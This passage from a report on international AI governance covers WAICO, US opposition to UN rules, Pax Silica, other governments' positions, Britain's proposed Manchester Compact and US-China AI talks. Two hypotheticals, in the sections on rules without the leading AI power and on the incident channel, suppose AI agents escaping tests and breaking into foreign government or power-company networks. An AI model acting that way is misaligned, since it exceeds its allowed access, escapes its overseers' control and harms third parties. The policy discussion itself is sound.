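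Supporters say WAICO meets a demand from poorer countries. In June the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented it as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide, and its report on the conference, *World AI Conference* (2026), consists mostly of foreign participants welcoming it. CGTN is not an independent source, but the demand is real. Caixin Global reports that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted practical results, including wider access to advanced models and computing power. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan offered to host a regional office. Both leaders could want these things without sharing Beijing's views on censorship.

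For now, Blablová's reading fits the evidence best. WAICO has announced no projects of its own, and Xi's offers in Shanghai, including the training places and the MAZU weather system, were promises from China, which could carry them out without a new organisation. Caster warns about what could happen once WAICO starts training officials and agreeing on standards, and that warning should not be dismissed just because the Council has not met yet. Blablová also sees a possible benefit that Caster does not discuss. If WAICO encouraged stricter safety testing of Chinese models, people in the many countries where those models are already used would be better off.

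### Does it fit Guterres's own principle?

Guterres said a handful of countries cannot govern AI. In the same speech, he praised WAICO, which China proposed, hosts and was the first to ratify.

In WAICO's defence, it is open to all states and gives each of them one vote. It involves 38 countries, most of which have had little influence over AI rules until now. In a full Council, China would need the support of 25 other members to carry a contested decision. The G7 countries' absence is at least partly their own choice.

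This is a fair answer as far as votes are concerned, except that an applicant needs the Council's approval. The United States or Japan could apply, but if all 38 members voted, 13 of them could keep either country out.

The reply is weaker on resources. By the Scientific Panel's figures, China has more computing power and produces more notable models than all other countries, excluding the United States, combined, and many of those countries have not signed. Almost all the advanced resources that WAICO's members could share would therefore have to come from China. Kenya could vote against a Chinese proposal on standards, but might hesitate if it hoped to receive Chinese chips the following month. The same doubt applies to US-led groups such as Pax Silica.

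WAICO does not really break the principle yet, because it does not govern anyone. Its rules would apply only to countries that chose to join, and the American companies that lead the field are not based in any of them. The conflict would become serious if WAICO's standards spread to countries that had no vote on them, for example through cheap Chinese systems with the standards built in. Guterres could have raised this in Shanghai by asking WAICO to bring its draft standards to the Global Dialogue, where all 193 UN members can comment.

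## Why does the United States reject global AI governance, and where do other governments stand?

The US government says that international rules would hold back American AI companies, intrude on national sovereignty and give China a say in how the technology develops. It cooperates with other countries on AI but wants to choose the partners and subjects itself. In 2026 it recruited allies to a supply-chain partnership and agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Most other governments support the UN's work on AI, although they want different things from it.

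### What American officials have said

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the United States as alone in pushing back. Kratsios also dismissed existential risk, the idea that AI could destroy humanity, as an "ideological fixation". American officials missed the launch of the Global Dialogue the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

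This broke with earlier policy. In Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles and welcomed similar ones from the G20, a group of large economies. Under President Joe Biden, it led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. After Kratsios spoke, Axios (2025) warned that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters.

In a statement published by the UN's disarmament office, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". Kratsios repeated his rejection at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, arguing that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States still joined the summit's declaration,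 which contained no concrete commitments.

In June, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top economic official, said he was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). But he saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and risks to physical infrastructure. The administration had not yet decided how far to go.

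The United States skipped the launch of the Dialogue but took part in the first full one, in Geneva in July. Over 60 ministers attended, but the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office. According to Tanner and colleagues, she talked about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, but added that his government would watch the technology closely.

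Trump's tone then softened. Reuters reported in early November that he had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He now seems to accept that AI is dangerous enough to need safeguards, but he has not changed his position on whether an international body should set them.

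### How good are the reasons?

The complaint about innovation appears in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which says that many international efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. This is a poor description of the UN's work, because the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel cannot regulate anyone, and the UN's technology envoy says the risk framework Guterres proposed in September is not regulation either. The complaint is more plausible as a prediction, because governments sometimes turn voluntary principles into law. An American company could then face dozens of national rules based on one UN text that the US government disliked.

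The sovereignty argument is harder to sustain, because Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind the United States and it can veto any Security Council resolution that would. America's critics also appeal to sovereignty. CSIS notes that many developing countries stressed it when the Assembly created the two UN bodies. They meant that governments, not only Western experts, should shape the Scientific Panel. For a country that imports all its AI, joining an international forum is one of the few ways to gain some control.

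The distrust of UN bodies has some basis. The Action Plan accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and the Financial Times reported in 2019 that several were doing this at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. But the same plan tells officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, which is difficult to do without taking part in them. CSIS thinks the American withdrawal leaves a leadership gap that China is ready to fill.

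Rivalry with China is probably the main reason the United States rejects global AI governance. The administration wants American technology to become the world's default, so that other countries adopt American standards by buying American products. If a hospital in Ghana builds its records system on an American model, it also accepts the developer's decisions about what the model refuses to do, and Ghanaians have no vote on those decisions. The United States has over 70% of the world's AI computing power, so it has little to gain from negotiating such decisions with 192 other countries.

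Nonzero's critical essay *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* says Trump regards global governance itself as a form of "coercion and dominance". If so, better-designed UN proposals would not persuade him.

### Pax Silica

The main American alternative is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. It aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals among friendly countries. Ten new partners joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. This brought the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the principles separately. The United States and 34 other nations also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours a pro-growth approach to AI.

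Pax Silica's members include the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States, which are home to ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, the companies that dominate the chip supply chain. If the three governments acted together, they could decide who gets advanced AI chips, which no majority in the UN General Assembly could do.

So far, Pax Silica has done much less. The State Department is offering three grants of $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total, which is 5% of what Guterres wanted for his Global Fund for AI. The grants will fund a system that records where chips and minerals come from and helps trusted shipments clear customs faster, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. In the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe, several participants asked what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had published no framework or roadmap.

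Many signatories also wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. This is a serious problem for the strategy. Kratsios has offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure, but they would have limited sovereignty if officials in Washington could delay their access to new models.

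Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica three weeks before it signed the agreement founding WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation. It has minerals that the United States wants, a long border with China, and a president who spoke on the same stage as Xi. Neither group asked it to leave the other. Belonging to both is easy while Pax Silica is based on a non-binding declaration and WAICO has yet to start work. It could become harder if, for example, Pax Silica's customs system came to treat Chinese components as untrusted.

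Kazakhstan appears to be the only member of both. It is much more common for countries to belong to Pax Silica and take part in the UN's work. Costa Rica, which with Spain led the negotiations on the Dialogue and the Panel, has signed Pax Silica, and so has El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the Geneva meeting.

### China's case, and its stake in it

Xi said in Shanghai that AI should be a "symphony of global cooperation", not a solo performance by one country. Ng and Chan reported that he also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI and the placing of one country's security above that of others. At the Security Council in 2025, the Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers" and warned against letting AI governance become a game for a club of wealthy nations.

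China has a direct interest in this principle because the United States restricts its access to advanced chips on security grounds. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, was still the best China could buy under licence. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new controls also cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent access to chips they cannot import. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both Bessent's statement and the new controls.

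Governments have never agreed on who should decide whether a security concern is "overstretched". World Trade Organization rules let a country restrict trade when it considers this necessary for its essential security. When China challenged the American chip controls there in 2022, the United States replied that such decisions were not for the organisation to review. China has also cited national security to restrict exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and magnets, so it seems to object mainly to controls that hurt China.

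The objection still appeals to countries that could be cut off next. It also fits China's preference for standards set by consensus among governments, which would dilute American influence. But China does not rely on the UN alone. Xi skipped the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, according to Slodkowski, and agreed on AI talks with Trump at the White House that same week.

### Where other governments stand

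The **European Union** supports the UN process and has joined Pax Silica. In Geneva, its representative, Roberto Viola, said that governments need trustworthy evidence from independent scientists and warned them not to compete by weakening their rules. The EU also has binding AI rules, which American officials dislike. In April, Helberg said in Brussels that Europe was falling behind in technology and would be unable to catch up for years.

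**France** wants both oversight and a larger share of the industry. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and models, and that countries must be able to audit AI systems "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". Guterres has made a similar complaint about companies. But Macron also said that a race to build frontier models was under way and that France intended to take part.

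**India** has avoided committing to one approach. It hosted the New Delhi summit, belongs to Pax Silica and nominated a centre to the UN's Capacity Network, but has not signed the WAICO agreement. It is more resistant to international rules on weapons, and in December 2023 was one of four countries to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

**African governments** mostly emphasise access to AI. Dozens of them backed a declaration in Kigali in April 2025 that included plans for a $60 billion African AI fund. Most also belong to the Group of 77. Speaking for the group in 2025, Iraq asked the Global Dialogue to address gaps in infrastructure, technical capacity and skills. By the end of July, 13 of Africa's 54 countries had signed the WAICO agreement. Rwanda was not among them. Its president, Paul Kagame, launched a commission with the ITU and the head of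 the American company Salesforce to bring together heads of state and technology executives.

**Small island states** have focused more on protection. In 2023, members of the Caribbean Community, most of them small islands, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Barbados co-hosted the Bridgetown summit on AI safety, where its prime minister wanted a way to cut off dangerous models. These countries have little AI industry to protect and would struggle to recover from a serious attack on their banks or power grids.

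Brazil went further than any of these governments in September, when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel.

Governments that support UN talks on AI may still disagree about what the UN should do. The Stimson Center, a US think tank, found that states were divided on whether the Security Council should have any role in AI. A government that wants cheap chips and one that wants compulsory testing can both praise the Dialogue, and their differences may become clear only when someone drafts a rule.

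### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction.

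The G20 has an advantage over the UN for this purpose. Its members include the United States, China, India, the EU and the African Union, and its leaders meet every year, so Trump or Xi would have to deal with the proposal in person. In 2019 the group also adopted AI principles that the first Trump administration welcomed. Chatham House had suggested in August that Britain could bring countries together on AI, because it has a strong safety research base, belongs to Pax Silica and talks to both Washington and Beijing.

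But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the text or insist on weakening it. Human control should be easy to agree on, since Trump and Xi have both endorsed a version of it. Independent checks look much harder to reconcile with opposition to "any form of robust regulation". The Compact would also leave out most of the world's countries, at least at first. Guterres's principle would require some way for countries outside the G20, such as Barbados and Kazakhstan, to help write the text.

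Business Quarter reports that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. That weakens Britain's position somewhat, because it will be asking other countries to accept checks it has not yet imposed on companies at home.

### Can rules work without the leading AI power?

CSIS says the American rejection makes the Dialogue much less relevant in the near term, because meaningful global governance is difficult without the country that leads the technology. Experience with other technologies suggests that the difficulty depends on what the rules are for.

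The United States plants more genetically modified crops than any other country, but it never joined the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty with more than 170 parties that governs the movement of modified organisms across borders. Under the protocol, a company that wants to send modified seed to a member country for planting must first notify that country, which assesses the risk and decides whether to let the seed in. American exporters must comply to make the sale. The protocol gave importing countries control over what entered their fields, but it did not stop American companies from developing new crops or American farmers from growing them.

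Rules for AI products could work in a similar way. The EU, India and Brazil together have over 2 billion people. If all three banned chatbots that had not passed a child-safety test, most American developers would probably run the test. But the United States might retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory, and a country that depends on American chips would have to take that threat seriously.

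Import rules do much less about dangers that arise before a sale. When an AI agent being tested in California breaks into a government website in Australia, nobody has imported the agent. The same is true when a developer uses a model only internally or when thieves steal one.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines tested whether a norm can restrain countries that refuse to join. The United States, China and Russia all stayed out, but the American military used almost no such mines for decades. The restraint weakened when the security situation changed. In 2024 the United States supplied landmines to Ukraine, and Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states later left the treaty because they feared Russia. American and Chinese leaders already treat falling behind in AI as a threat, so an AI norm they had not accepted would probably restrain them less than the landmine ban did.

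Countries can therefore protect their own users without the United States, especially if large markets act together. But controlling how American or Chinese companies develop frontier models would require those two governments to act at home or agree with each other.

### What have the US-China talks produced?

They have produced two agreements in principle, but neither government has published a procedure for carrying them out.

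Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Xi's visit to the White House, the two sides announced a standing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, but they did not agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term, while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its text.

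Outlining an agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This overlaps with what Guterres asked of leading AI countries in September, but other countries would learn only what the two governments chose to share.

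The second agreement came on 19 November in Shenzhen. By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is broader than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also much looser than the rule Guterres wants for autonomous weapons. A general could order an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets without breaking the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

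The incident channel is the more practical result, but it too is undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who will staff it, which incidents qualify or how the other side should respond to a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and got into a Chinese power company's network, a quick warning might prevent retaliation. But the American official who gave it would be admitting that the software came from the United States, and Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe that the escape was an accident.

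Washington and Moscow faced similar questions during the Cold War. They set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree until 1971 on a list of events that required a warning, such as an unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The United States and China have a less encouraging record. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.
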